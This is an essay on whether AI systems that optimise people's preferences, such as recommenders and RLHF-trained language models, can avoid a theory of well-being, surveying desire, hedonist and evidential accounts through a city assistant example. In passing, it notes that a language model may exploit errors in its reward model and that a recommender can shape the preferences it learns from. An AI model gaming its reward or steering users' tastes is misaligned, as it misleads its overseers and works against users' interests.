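# Can AI systems that optimise people's preferences avoid a theory of well-being?

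## What preference-optimising systems do, and what a theory of well-being is

A preference-optimising system is software that decides what to show, write or do by estimating which option people would choose or rate most highly. Video platforms, news feeds, online shops and chatbots all use such systems. Their makers often defend them by saying that the company does not have to decide what makes a life go well, because users decide that for themselves and the software supplies what they pick. A theory of well-being is an account of what makes a life go well, and philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about which theory is right. The defence matters most when the operator is a public body, because a city or state serves people who disagree about the good life and who mostly cannot switch to another provider.

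### How a recommender learns from clicks

A recommender system selects and personalises content, usually without the user having typed a query. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) lists social media, news, music and video streaming, shopping and advertising among its uses. One example is the social network X, which published the code of its ranking system in January 2026, according to the marketing trade site PPC Land. The documentation says that the software behind the "For You" feed first gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform. A neural network then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways, and the feed ranks posts by a weighted combination of those probabilities.

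Each time a user sees an item, the platform records what the user does next. Engineers train the network until its predictions fit those records, then apply it to items the user has not yet seen. *SurvEval* (2026) describes a recent design for re-ordering a list of recommendations. The design uses a separate predictor for each kind of reaction (clicks, watch time, likes, shares) and combines their outputs in a weighted sum. In training, an item that drew no reaction counts once, while an item that drew one counts in proportion to the size of the reaction, so an hour of viewing affects the predictions much more than a minute does.

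Users supply the reactions, but someone at the platform decides which reactions count and for how much. If a reply weighs ten times as much as a like, posts that start arguments will rank higher. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that a person may reply to a post out of anger, click on it only to find out what it is, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. They conclude that engagement is some evidence of what people value but is not equivalent to it, and that an explicit like is better evidence than a click. Stray and colleagues observe that a designer who stops optimising engagement still has to optimise something else, and that telling a news recommender to avoid falsehoods does not settle which true stories it should show.

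### How a language model learns from comparisons

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. At that stage it continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a large model at this stage that was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the right name, then continued with fragments of web-page text about state governors and plant breeders' rights.

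The book takes its title from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method developers use to turn such a model into an assistant. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe its three stages in statistical terms. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers that people have written. They then ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score predicting how highly people would rate it. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

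The reward model usually rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)).

In one of the survey's examples, a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the Ramaphosa answer. Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2 and the Zuma answer 1. By the formula, the chance that a rater prefers the Ramaphosa answer is then 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. Here the penalty is about 0.31; had the user preferred the Zuma answer, it would have been about 1.31. Many thousands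 of small adjustments that reduce this penalty push the scores of preferred answers up and those of rejected answers down. In the final stage, developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, because otherwise the language model may exploit errors in the reward model instead of giving better answers.

Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same 0.73. The comparisons therefore rank answers against one another without fixing a zero point, the level above which an answer does its reader any good. Lambert notes that the preferred answer need not be correct, since every answer on offer may be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the labels as "judgments made under instructions, cultural context, time pressure, and possible ambiguity", and a rater may reward confidence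 in a wrong answer. The raters are also often paid annotators, not the people who will later use the system.

RLHF is now one part of this later training, which Lambert says also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons. Developers still use preferences mainly for tasks where a program can't check the answer, such as giving advice about how to spend one's time.

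### Three kinds of preference, and where the idea came from

"What people want" can mean several things. A revealed preference is what an observer infers a person wants from choices such as clicks, purchases or time spent. A stated preference is what a person says they want in a request, a rating, a survey or a vote. An idealised preference is what a person would want if they were better informed, more reflective or free of specified errors.

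Recommenders work mainly from revealed preferences, and reward models mainly from stated ones. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, class direct comparisons between options as stated preferences, but picking one of two answers on a screen is also a choice, and other writers class it as revealed preference. No platform can log an idealised preference, so someone has to infer it or create conditions in which people come closer to it. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), a study of how platforms set their recommenders' goals, names "informed and deliberative preferences" as a possible target for future systems. These kinds of preference often diverge. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, relates the divergence to what psychologists call the attitude–behaviour gap, and adds that an action may misrepresent what people care about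 because their circumstances restrict their choices or because they are trading one value off against another.

The practice of inferring people's preferences from their choices comes from economics. Pleasure and pain are in people's heads, which makes them hard to measure and especially hard to compare between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* says that economists therefore came to see well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, which choices could reveal and money could help to measure. AI researchers adopted this view but added noise to the link between preferences and choices. In the choice model that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the most common in the field, the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its expected utility. With two options and a standard noise level, this model is the Bradley–Terry formula.

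Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, argue that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, adopted revealed-preference theory mostly without considering alternatives. They annotated 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. By their count, 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation.

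These figures need some care because the team found its papers by following citations to four well-known works, all closely tied to training on human preferences, so preference methods would probably dominate the sample. Annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, which is weak agreement after correcting for chance. The field has also had critics. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who attack the same "preferentist" approach, cite objections going back to 2018, and Lambert raises the worry that theories of revealed preference are attempts to derive an "ought" from an "is". The best-supported finding is that most of these papers use preferences without explaining their conception of human values.

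### Theories of well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is good for a person in itself. Money is good for most people, but as a means to other things. A kind act may be morally good and good for someone else, but it may or may not be good for the person who did it. A substantive theory of well-being is a claim about which things are good for a person in themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts such theories into three families.

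Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The standard test of this view is Robert Nozick's experience machine. The machine would give you whatever experiences you would find most valuable or enjoyable, such as those of writing a great novel, for the rest of your life, and you would not know you were in it. If simple hedonism is right, life in the machine is at least as good for you as an equally pleasant life outside. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a bad mistake.

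Desire theorists hold that well-being consists in getting what one wants. The preference-satisfaction theory, which says that a person's well-being consists in getting what they prefer, is one version of this view. Desire theorists can explain what is missing in the experience machine, since a person who wanted to write a novel has not written one there. They disagree about which desires count. A young man who grew up in a monastery, and has no conception of working as a cook or a gardener, may choose to remain a monk when another life would have suited him better. Cases like his lead many desire theorists to count the desires a person would have with fuller information.

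Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people for reasons other than the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. A desire theorist can accept that this is the best life for her, while a list theorist can reply that she is missing much that would be good for her. Critics usually object that such lists are elitist, and some philosophers partly accommodate this objection by saying that the listed goods benefit only people who also enjoy or want them.

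Theories in different families can support the same recommendations. A hedonist and a desire theorist might agree that pleasant experiences are what make life good, the hedonist because they are pleasant and the desire theorist because people want them. Two engineers could likewise approve every recommendation a system makes while holding different theories, so one cannot infer the theory from the output.

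### What constitutes well-being and what is evidence of it

An election shows the difference between the two. Under the usual rules, getting the most votes constitutes winning, while opinion polls are evidence of who will win. A candidate who leads in every poll but gets fewer votes has lost, however refined the polling was.

People can connect preferences with well-being in two ways. On the preference-satisfaction theory, preferences of the right kind determine what is good for a person, so there is no further fact about the person's good for them to miss. On the evidential view, preferences are evidence of what is good for a person. They are often the best information available, since people usually know a lot about their own lives, but they are open to correction. Li reports that some economists call preference satisfaction a suitable proxy for welfare. This moves them towards the evidential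 view, perhaps without their meaning to, because a proxy stands in for something other than itself.

Believers in the preference-satisfaction theory and people who hold the evidential view both treat a click as evidence of a preference, since a finger can slip or a headline can mislead. The first group thinks that satisfying the preference is itself good for the person, while the second treats the preference as only evidence of what is good for them. On the evidential view, then, errors can arise both in inferring a preference from a click and in inferring what is good for the person from that preference. Better measurement helps only with the first inference.

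### Why preferences appeal to a public body

A city that builds one picture of the good life into a public service uses public money and authority to favour some citizens' convictions over others', whereas a company that misjudges its customers loses some of them. The city can avoid this by following residents' preferences. People who want to spend the evening praying, lifting weights or at the pub can each get what they asked for, and the city need not publish a ranking of the three. Residents can also see and contest a record of what they asked for more easily than an official's opinion of what is good for them. Some philosophers defend this approach on principle. On their view, pragmatic subjectivism, public decisions should follow people's own ideas of their good, whatever well-being really is.

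Whether a city can avoid a theory of well-being in this way depends on what "avoiding" means. It could mean that the officials and engineers hold no theory, so they have no view on what well-being is. It could mean that they rely on no theory, so they may have private views, but no decision about the system, such as which signals to count or how to weigh them, requires any of those views to be true. Or it could mean that they impose no theory, so the system does not steer residents away from their own idea of the good and towards somebody else's.

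Holding a theory of well-being, imposing one and relying on one are different things, and a city can avoid one without avoiding another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a person can consistently combine a highly élitist conception of well-being with a strict liberal ban on interfering in other people's lives. Such a person holds a theory but doesn't impose it. Conversely, a team with no opinions about well-being might rank evening events by how long residents look at them, then tell the council that the service makes residents' lives better. The team holds no theory, but its claim depends on some link between looking and living well. Engineers sometimes make a promise that amounts to relying on no theory, which is a much stronger claim than imposing none. For example, Smart and colleagues quote a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and others whose approach is supposed to be "agnostic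 to the ethical paradigm", provided that people can supply enough feedback.

### A city assistant

Suppose a city runs an assistant that sends residents a weekly message recommending evening activities from the municipal calendar. One resident opens nearly every listing for a comedy night and has booked four since the spring. In the city's annual survey, however, she asked for more evening sessions at the public pool and ticked "sport and fitness" as what she would like more of. Then one Sunday she looks through the whole month's calendar, thinks back to last winter, and concludes that she would most like to return to the choir she left when her son was born, though she has hardly opened its page.

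The comedy nights are her revealed preference and the pool is her stated one. Her considered judgment in favour of the choir is the closest available to an idealised preference, but she may be missing relevant facts, such as that most of her old friends have left the choir too. A hedonist would ask which of the three she would enjoy most, over the whole winter as well as on the night. A desire theorist would have to decide which of her preferences counts. An objective-list theorist might ask where she would find friendship or learn something.

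The message has room for one recommendation at the top. The same software writes to her neighbours, one of whom thinks evenings should be devoted to God and another who would consider choir practice a waste of a Thursday. The assistant can also affect the signals it works from. If it puts comedy first all autumn, her taste for comedy may grow, which researchers call preference shaping. Her clicks in December will then partly reflect what it recommended in September.

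## The view that well-being consists in getting what one wants

The city's engineers might put comedy at the top of the resident's message simply because she keeps booking it. If asked how this benefits her, they could appeal to the preference-satisfaction theory. If that theory is true, showing that a system gives people what they prefer is enough to show that it benefits them. Heathwood states the simplest version in the handbook chapter *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*. On this version, a person gains whenever something she wants comes about and loses whenever it doesn't, and stronger desires count for more. This holds even if she doesn't feel satisfied or never finds out what happened.

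### The case for the theory

The economist John Harsanyi, whom Heathwood quotes, called the underlying principle "preference autonomy". He wrote that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Harsanyi thus treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself, whereas earlier economists such as A. C. Pigou had used desires only as an indirect measure of people's states of mind.

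Philosophers usually argue for the theory from cases of indifference. For example, a benefactor might give a man free seats at the best choral concerts for life, though he is indifferent to music and no amount of explanation changes that. It is hard to say what good the seats do him. The philosopher Peter Railton held that what is good for a person must be something he would find at least somewhat attractive if he were rational and aware. Railton thought that denying this would mean accepting "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, adds that if people's good had no connection with their motives, it would be puzzling that they normally take an interest in it.

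The theory also explains why different things are good for different people. One neighbour benefits from an evening at the pub and another from an evening of prayer because each gets what he wants, so the theory doesn't need a list of goods with exceptions. Heathwood suggests that friendship and knowledge look like universal goods because nearly everyone wants them. If someone had no interest at all in either, the claim that they would do her no good is at least as plausible as the claim that they would benefit her.

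Railton's principle supports only half of the theory, however. It rules out benefits that don't appeal to a person at all, but it doesn't imply that everything that appeals to her benefits her. Someone could accept the principle and hold that friendship is good only for people who want it, while counting blades of grass is good for nobody, even those who want to do it. Defenders of the preference-satisfaction theory have to show that wanting something is enough. One way to argue for this, which Heathwood describes, is to start from the modest idea that getting what you want is at least one good thing, suppose that it is the only one, and see whether that supposition survives attempts to refute it. The argument therefore depends heavily on how the theory handles a set of standard problem cases.

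### Mistaken beliefs

Heathwood imagines that he badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. On the simplest version of the theory, eating the pie benefits him. Most theorists respond by idealising, which means they count only what he would want if he knew the facts.

Heathwood prefers to keep the theory unchanged and count the effects on all of the person's desires. Suppose the person's desire for the pie has strength 5, and the allergic reaction would frustrate other desires with a combined strength of 40. Eating the pie is then good for him in itself, by 5, but bad for him overall, by 35. This method avoids guessing what he would want if he knew more, but it requires strengths of desire that one can add and subtract.

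Idealising preferences raises its own difficulty, because what a person would want if fully informed may not be good for him as he is. James Griffin, for example, would want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but he has not acquired the taste, so eating it now would not benefit him. Many theorists therefore ask what a person's informed self, known as an ideal advisor, would want for his actual self. But the advisor might despise his ignorant counterpart and wish him ill. Stipulating that the advisor wants only what is good for the actual person makes the definition circular, because it then defines a person's good as what someone who wants that good would want for him.

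David Enoch has asked why anyone who thinks that desires create value should correct, or "idealise", them. People replace a watch's weak battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. If it did, a weak battery could not make the reading wrong. Enoch suspects that theorists who idealise desires are likewise trying to track a good that exists independently of desire. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies with the example of testing which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester cleanses the person's palate between flavours and varies the order so that the person responds to what each flavour is really like. The tester does this without any view about which flavour ought to win. This is a good answer for ice cream, where tasting one flavour leaves the taster much the same person.

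### Whether one fully informed viewpoint exists

On a full-information account, what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew everything about the lives open to her, including what each would be like to live. Sobel, an early critic of such accounts, lists Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Harsanyi among the theorists who have endorsed or developed them. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the approach is unworkable. His central reason, in a passage quoted by Murphy (1999), is that the limitations these accounts remove help to shape people's capacity to value things as they do.

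The monk who grew up in a monastery illustrates the difficulty, because his advisor has to learn what it is like to be a monk and what it is like to be a cook. *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern's summary of the debate, distinguishes two models of such an advisor in Sobel's argument. On the "serial" model, the advisor lives the lives one after another, but if he remembers running a kitchen, he cannot find out what the monastery is like for someone who has never known anything else. On the "amnesia" model, he forgets each life before the next begins, so he ends up with several verdicts from different points of view and needs a further rule for combining them.

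Rosati's *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raises two objections, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. One concerns the advisor's authority. For example, a woman may freely point out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how this feels to them, but she may have none, and may not care what an empathetic version of herself would recommend. Railton's principle then counts against the repaired theory, since the advisor's wishes may matter as little to her as the concerts did to the man who dislikes music.

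Rosati also objects that the idea of such an advisor may be incoherent. Choosing between a life of close attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means cultivating certain sensibilities or stifling them, whereas choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream leaves a person's tastes unchanged. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no settled personality on which to base a preference.

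Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He also observes that the objections apply only to full information, and that an account based on what a person can know might escape them. Gwern reports a similar reply from the philosopher Stephen Campbell, who argues that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise. These replies are convincing for small choices, such as whether to spend Thursdays at the pool or in the choir. They are less convincing for choices that would turn someone into a different sort of person, where the theory may yield no ranking.

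Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, drops the requirement that preferences be fully informed. He defends the view that well-being consists in satisfying the reasonably consistent preferences people can form on the basis of accurate information and considered judgment. Someone who inconsistently prefers the pool to comedy, comedy to the choir and the choir to the pool might pay a little for each swap, and after three swaps she would have the same activity she started with and less money.

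Critics object that people have no well-informed, consistent inner self for economists to discover. Fumagalli replies that the theory doesn't depend on one, and cites a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. Under this method, one option is unambiguously better for a person than another if she never chooses the other when both are available. If her choice changes with something irrelevant, such as the order of items on a screen, the analyst leaves the question open unless one of the choices rests on a demonstrable mistake. Bernheim admits that the method may settle little where people's choices are pervasively inconsistent.

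Fumagalli concedes that attempts to reconstruct informed preferences typically depend on evaluative assumptions about welfare. He attributes this to the notion of welfare, which is partly evaluative whatever theory one holds. That is a fair defence against rival theorists, who make such assumptions too, but it doesn't help an engineer who turned to preferences to avoid making them.

### Strangers, sacrifices and compulsions

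Better information does not solve every problem with the theory. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease, and strongly wanting him to recover. The two never meet again, and Parfit never learns that the stranger has recovered. On the simplest version of the theory, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he found implausible.

Mark Overvold proposed counting only desires for things that could not happen unless the person existed. This excludes the desire for a stranger's recovery in Parfit's case, but it also excludes a fan's desire that her team win, and a win surely can be good for a devoted fan. Heathwood suggests that a fulfilled desire benefits a person only if she knows it has been fulfilled. On this view, the fan benefits when she learns that her team won, but a secret affair does not harm a partner who never finds out. Some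 philosophers reject that consequence, and others accept that the stranger's recovery benefits the person who wanted it.

Self-sacrifice raises a similar problem. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) gives an example in which you and a friend both secretly crave the last slice of pizza. You let your friend have it, and all evening you go on craving the slice while still preferring that your friend got it. If your good consists in getting what you most prefer, you acted in your own interest and made no sacrifice. In a more serious example, you divert a runaway trolley onto yourself to save five people. A theorist can count this as a sacrifice by adding up fulfilled desires over a lifetime, because dying early lowers the total. That reply doesn't work for the pizza, because giving up the slice doesn't reduce your future satisfactions.

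Adding up fulfilled desires creates another problem. Parfit imagines offering to inject you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another injection, which he will always supply. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful. Your lifetime total would rise because you would fulfil a strong desire every day, yet few people would accept the offer. Parfit proposes counting only global desires, which concern one's life as a whole or a large part of it. Most people don't want to be addicts, so the drug would no longer count as benefiting them. But someone who on the whole prefers to die to save five others would still get what he globally wants, so the problem of self-sacrifice returns.

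Heathwood's solution is to distinguish two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get, so she wants to do anything she does voluntarily. In the other sense, she wants what she is genuinely attracted to, meaning that it appeals to her and she views the prospect with some enthusiasm. Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction bears on well-being. You were attracted to the pizza and gave it up, so you made a sacrifice. The addict takes the drug without finding it appealing, so the injections do him no good. Nor does turning on radios benefit the man in Warren Quinn's example, who has a brute disposition to turn on any radio he sees.

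If Heathwood is right, the click logs that recommenders learn from record behavioural desires, which are the wrong kind for a theory of well-being. People reveal a behavioural desire whenever they choose something, whether or not it attracts them. Economists favour this sense of desire partly because they can measure it, but Heathwood answers that being easy to measure does not make a theory of welfare true. His solution works for Parfit's addict because the drug holds no appeal for him, but it does not deal with compulsions that involve attraction. On Heathwood's view, someone who finds each video in a feed appealing and later regrets the evening still benefits from every video, though the regret may count against the total.

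A desire to be badly off creates a paradox for this theory. Suppose it is a person's only desire. If he is badly off, his desire is satisfied, so the theory implies that he is not badly off. If he is not badly off, his desire is frustrated, so the theory implies that he is. In *The problem of defective desires*, Heathwood (2005) argues that such desires either are not truly defective or are defective in a way that is consistent with the theory.

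A desire to be badly off leads to a contradiction only when it outweighs everything else in the person's life. Suppose a man is badly off when his total well-being is below zero, and his other desires contribute −10. If his desire to be badly off has strength 4, fulfilling it brings him to −6, so he is consistently badly off. If it has strength 15, fulfilling it would bring him to +5, so he would not be badly off and the desire would fail. But its failure would bring him to −25, so he would be badly off and the desire would be fulfilled. A holder of the theory can avoid this by excluding desires about one's own well-being, but that adds another restriction on which desires count.

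### What a designer takes on

If a designer defends the city's assistant by saying that residents' lives go better when they get what they want, she has adopted a substantive theory of well-being. She could avoid this by treating preferences only as evidence of well-being, but then she would have to say when they are good evidence. If she keeps the theory, she has to decide whether to build each of the repairs into the assistant.

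If every desire counts and is measured by the choices it produces, comedy comes first because the resident booked it four times. If only genuine attraction counts, the city also needs some sign of what she looks forward to, since she may have gone for a friend's sake. A designer who counts informed preferences should have the assistant tell her that most of her old friends have left the choir before asking whether she wants to return, and someone has to decide which other facts to mention. A designer who excludes desires about other people may have to discount her survey request for more pool sessions, because she may have been thinking of the neighbours' children.

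Adding up desires also requires a zero point, which comparisons between answers don't supply. And choices don't reliably show how much someone benefits from having a desire fulfilled. Heathwood describes a museum visitor, Lois, who overhears people talking about dinosaurs and forms the desire not to be eaten by one. She would pay more to satisfy that desire than almost any other she has that day, but forming it and having it satisfied doesn't make her day any better.

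### Whether the theory is merely formal

A defender of the assistant might reply that the theory is merely formal, since it lists no good activities, and comedy, swimming and prayer count only because particular people want them. This is partly right, because a designer who holds the theory need not rank comedy above prayer.

Hedonists don't rank comedy above prayer, since they let people find pleasure wherever they can. Hedonism is still a substantive theory because it is a claim about what is good for people in itself, and so is the view that their good consists in getting what they want. That view also settles disputes that no rule of logic could settle. If it is true, objective-list theorists may well be wrong to say that Rawls's mathematician, who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, would have a poor life.

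Residents may not accept that their own well-being consists in getting what they want. Suppose the neighbour who devotes his evenings to God loses all desire to pray one winter. He may believe that this is when prayer would do him most good. If his good consists in satisfying his current desires, prayer no longer benefits him, and the assistant can replace it with whatever he clicks on. A designer might instead count the desires he would have if he were better informed, or his desires about his life as a whole. Prayer might then count as good for him again, but she would have had to choose a different version of the theory.

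Plant, in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, sorts the restrictions that theorists place on people's judgments about their lives. Some are formal, such as a ban on contradictions. Others are procedural, such as a requirement that the person had accurate information when she made the judgment. Others specify which goods she may count. For preferences, a consistency requirement would be formal and an information requirement procedural. Overvold's restriction depends on what a desire is for, so it is neither. The same is true of Harsanyi's proposal, reported by Fumagalli, to exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy. Harsanyi may have had moral reasons for this, but a system that follows him still has to consider what people want as well as how they came to want it.

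### Whether people decide for themselves what is good for them

Plant mainly argues that satisfying people's preferences is not the same as letting them decide what makes their lives go well. Parfit's addict may insist that the injections do not make his life better. If every desire counts by its strength, the theory implies that he is wrong, so he has not decided what makes his life go well. Hedonists override people's judgements in the same way. Plant describes a struggling artist who is miserable but firmly believes that life as a painter is better for her than life as an accountant. A hedonist must say that she would be better off as an accountant if that would make her happier.

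According to Plant, only life-satisfaction theories leave the decision to the person. On these theories, well-being consists in a person's own judgment of how her life is going overall. Researchers usually measure this judgment by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. Plant argues that the life-satisfaction view is the same as the theory that counts only global desires, because people judge their lives by comparing them with how they want them to go. If he is right, a city that wanted residents to decide for themselves would need to ask them about their lives as a whole rather than rely on their clicks on individual events.

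Plant then rejects the view. If people have complete authority over how well their lives are going, anyone can make her life perfect by deciding that it is, for any reason, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Governments could then improve people's lives by encouraging them to rate their lives more highly, without making anyone richer or healthier. An AI assistant that aimed to get people to rate their lives highly could do the same with a few well-chosen messages.

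This objection seems to count against Plant's claim that the two theories are identical. A woman who wants above all to raise a family, and has none, can rate her life as excellent, but that doesn't give her a family, and few people can change their deepest desires by deciding to. The objection is therefore weaker against a theory of global desires that requires the world to match what she wants than against a theory of ratings.

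Plant's other objection applies to both. A dog can suffer but presumably cannot assess its life as a whole, and neither can some people with cognitive disabilities. If well-being consists in such assessments, nothing can be good or bad for them, so a city could not help or harm some of the residents who depend on it most.

Even a life-satisfaction theory applies to people who reject it. Plant credits this point to the philosopher Roger Crisp in an earlier version of the paper, *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?* (2020). Suppose a resident says that her well-being consists in happiness, and not in whatever she thinks it consists in. A life-satisfaction theorist will agree that happiness is good for her, but only because she judges it to be, and she has just denied that explanation.

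## The view that preferences are only evidence of well-being

A designer can avoid many of these disputes by dropping the claim that a resident's well-being consists in getting what she wants. The resident's four bookings would then be only evidence that comedy nights are good for her.

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, used this argument to defend welfare economics, the branch of economics that judges policies by how well off they leave people. Welfare economists often use cost-benefit analysis. They estimate what people would pay for, say, longer opening hours at the pool, use that sum to measure how strongly people prefer them, and count satisfying the preference as a gain in welfare. Hausman and McPherson deny that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, because people want some things for other people's sake, and false beliefs can lead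 even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. But they argue that economists can keep the method, because it only needs preferences to be evidence of welfare. When people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them, whatever well-being turns out to be.

The cases that trouble desire theorists are less of a problem on this view. The man with the cherry allergy wants the pie because he has a false belief, so his desire for it is poor evidence of what is good for him. Parfit's wish for the stranger's recovery was not about his own good. A desire theorist has to change their account of what well-being is to exclude such desires, but an economist who treats desires as evidence can disregard them.

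The view also changes the reason for giving people what they want. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, argues that the best reason is that preferences are sometimes good evidence of what will benefit people, and that there is little reason to satisfy them when they are not. Kwarciński and Turek (2021), in *Can Normative Economics Be Convincing without the Notion of Well-Being?*, report one of his examples. A child begs for a toy after seeing an appealing advertisement, but her parents are convinced that the real toy would frighten her. They have good reason not to buy it, because they would have bought it to give her pleasure. Many people would accept this reasoning for a child but not for an adult who books a comedy night. A city that accepts it for both can no longer say that it follows residents' choices simply because residents made them.

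### When preferences are good evidence

Hersch (2015), in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out three conditions under which, according to Hausman, a person's choices are evidence of what is good for her. She must have true beliefs about her options, be competent to judge what is good for her, and be choosing with her own good in mind.

Hersch illustrates the conditions with a drink laced with arsenic. Someone who knows what is in the glass, judges that death would be bad for her and is acting in her own interest will not drink it. But she might drink it because she doesn't know what arsenic is, because distress has impaired her judgment, or because her death is the only way to convince the authorities that there is arsenic in the water supply. In each case, an observer who inferred from her choice that the drink was good for her would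 be wrong.

The city's engineers can check the first condition fairly easily by making sure that listings give the right date, price and performers. The other two are harder, because to tell whether a resident judges her own good well, an engineer seemingly needs to know what is good for her. Hausman admits this in a passage that Hersch quotes, where he writes that an economist cannot treat preferences as evidence "unless he or she has some notion of what is good for people". He thinks this notion comes from platitudes, such as that enjoyment adds to well-being and that illness reduces it. People can accept these without settling whether enjoyment is good in itself or good because people want it.

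For Hersch, a platitude is a claim about well-being that people commonly agree on, other things being equal. Most people would agree that a weekend of leisure is better for someone than a weekend at work, and they can still hold this even if one particular person could earn an extra million dollars by working.

Hersch suggests a more charitable interpretation, on which policy-makers use platitudes to test people's choices in easy cases and then extrapolate to similar hard ones. Without this extrapolation, platitudes may seem to make choices redundant, because the city already knows what is good for the resident where a platitude applies, and can't check whether she chooses well where none does. Suppose the calendar lists the same concert twice, in a warm hall near the resident's home and in a cold hall an hour away. If residents nearly always book the nearer one, the city has some reason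 to trust them when they choose between a concert and a swim, where no platitude applies. That reason is stronger the more alike the two choices are. People who are good at avoiding cold halls may be bad at foreseeing whether a year in a choir would make them less lonely.

Hausman (2022), in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare*, addresses a challenge from behavioural economics, which studies how people's decisions depart from the standard model of rational choice. If people's choices are often inconsistent or mistaken, economists can't simply rely on those choices to determine what makes people better off. Some economists look for the true preferences behind the ones people show. The economist Robert Sugden instead proposes judging policies by the opportunities they provide. Hausman rejects this proposal and recommends cautiously using preferences as indicators of well-being.

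Kwarciński and Turek list the factors that, on Hausman's account, make preferences weak indicators of well-being: false beliefs; poor judgment (probabilities easily confuse people); temporary incompetence from drugs, distress or lack of sleep; and aims other than one's own good, whether kind or malicious. Preferences are a useful guide when none of these factors is present, but when one is, an expert may know better than the person what is good for them. For example, economists understand pension plans better than most savers do, and Hausman thinks they may sometimes tell people which plan is good for them.

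Kwarciński and Turek object that observers often can't tell whether these factors are present. A test can detect drugs, but the city can't tell from a booking that the resident slept for three hours, or that she went to the comedy night to cheer up a friend. Even experts disagree about whether some beliefs are false, such as those about the long-term effects of Brexit. Kwarciński and Turek conclude that Hausman relies on intuition where he needs a theory of well-being, which people could at least debate. But the city could not learn from a theory of well-being how long the resident slept or what Brexit will do. Their objection is stronger against Hausman's requirement of good judgment, because the city may know all the facts about a resident and still lack a standard for good judgment.

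### Whether preferences are reliable, or the best evidence available

Someone can accept Hausman's conditions but doubt that people's preferences meet them often enough. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that Hausman and McPherson's defence is incomplete for this reason. Sarch thinks more work is needed to show that self-interested preferences are sufficiently reliable evidence of well-being, or at least in some sense the best evidence.

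The best available evidence can still be unreliable. If the only witness to a robbery saw it in the dark from 200 metres away, her testimony is the best evidence the police have, but a jury shouldn't convict on it alone. Similarly, bookings may be the best evidence the city has of what residents enjoy, but still not be reliable enough to decide which swimming pool to close.

A person's preferences can also reliably show which option is better for her without showing how much better it is. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, imagines choosing between two plans for five kindergarten children. Four prefer plan x and one prefers plan y, so x looks like the better plan. A messenger then explains that x offers the four a choice of 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, while the fifth child has a fatal illness and will get treatment only under y. No child's ranking has changed, but Pearce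 would now choose y at once. Pearce compares a person's ranking to a shadow cast by what the options are like for that person. The comparisons used to train a reward model have the same limitation, because a rater who barely cares which answer she gets and a rater whose health depends on it each contribute one choice.

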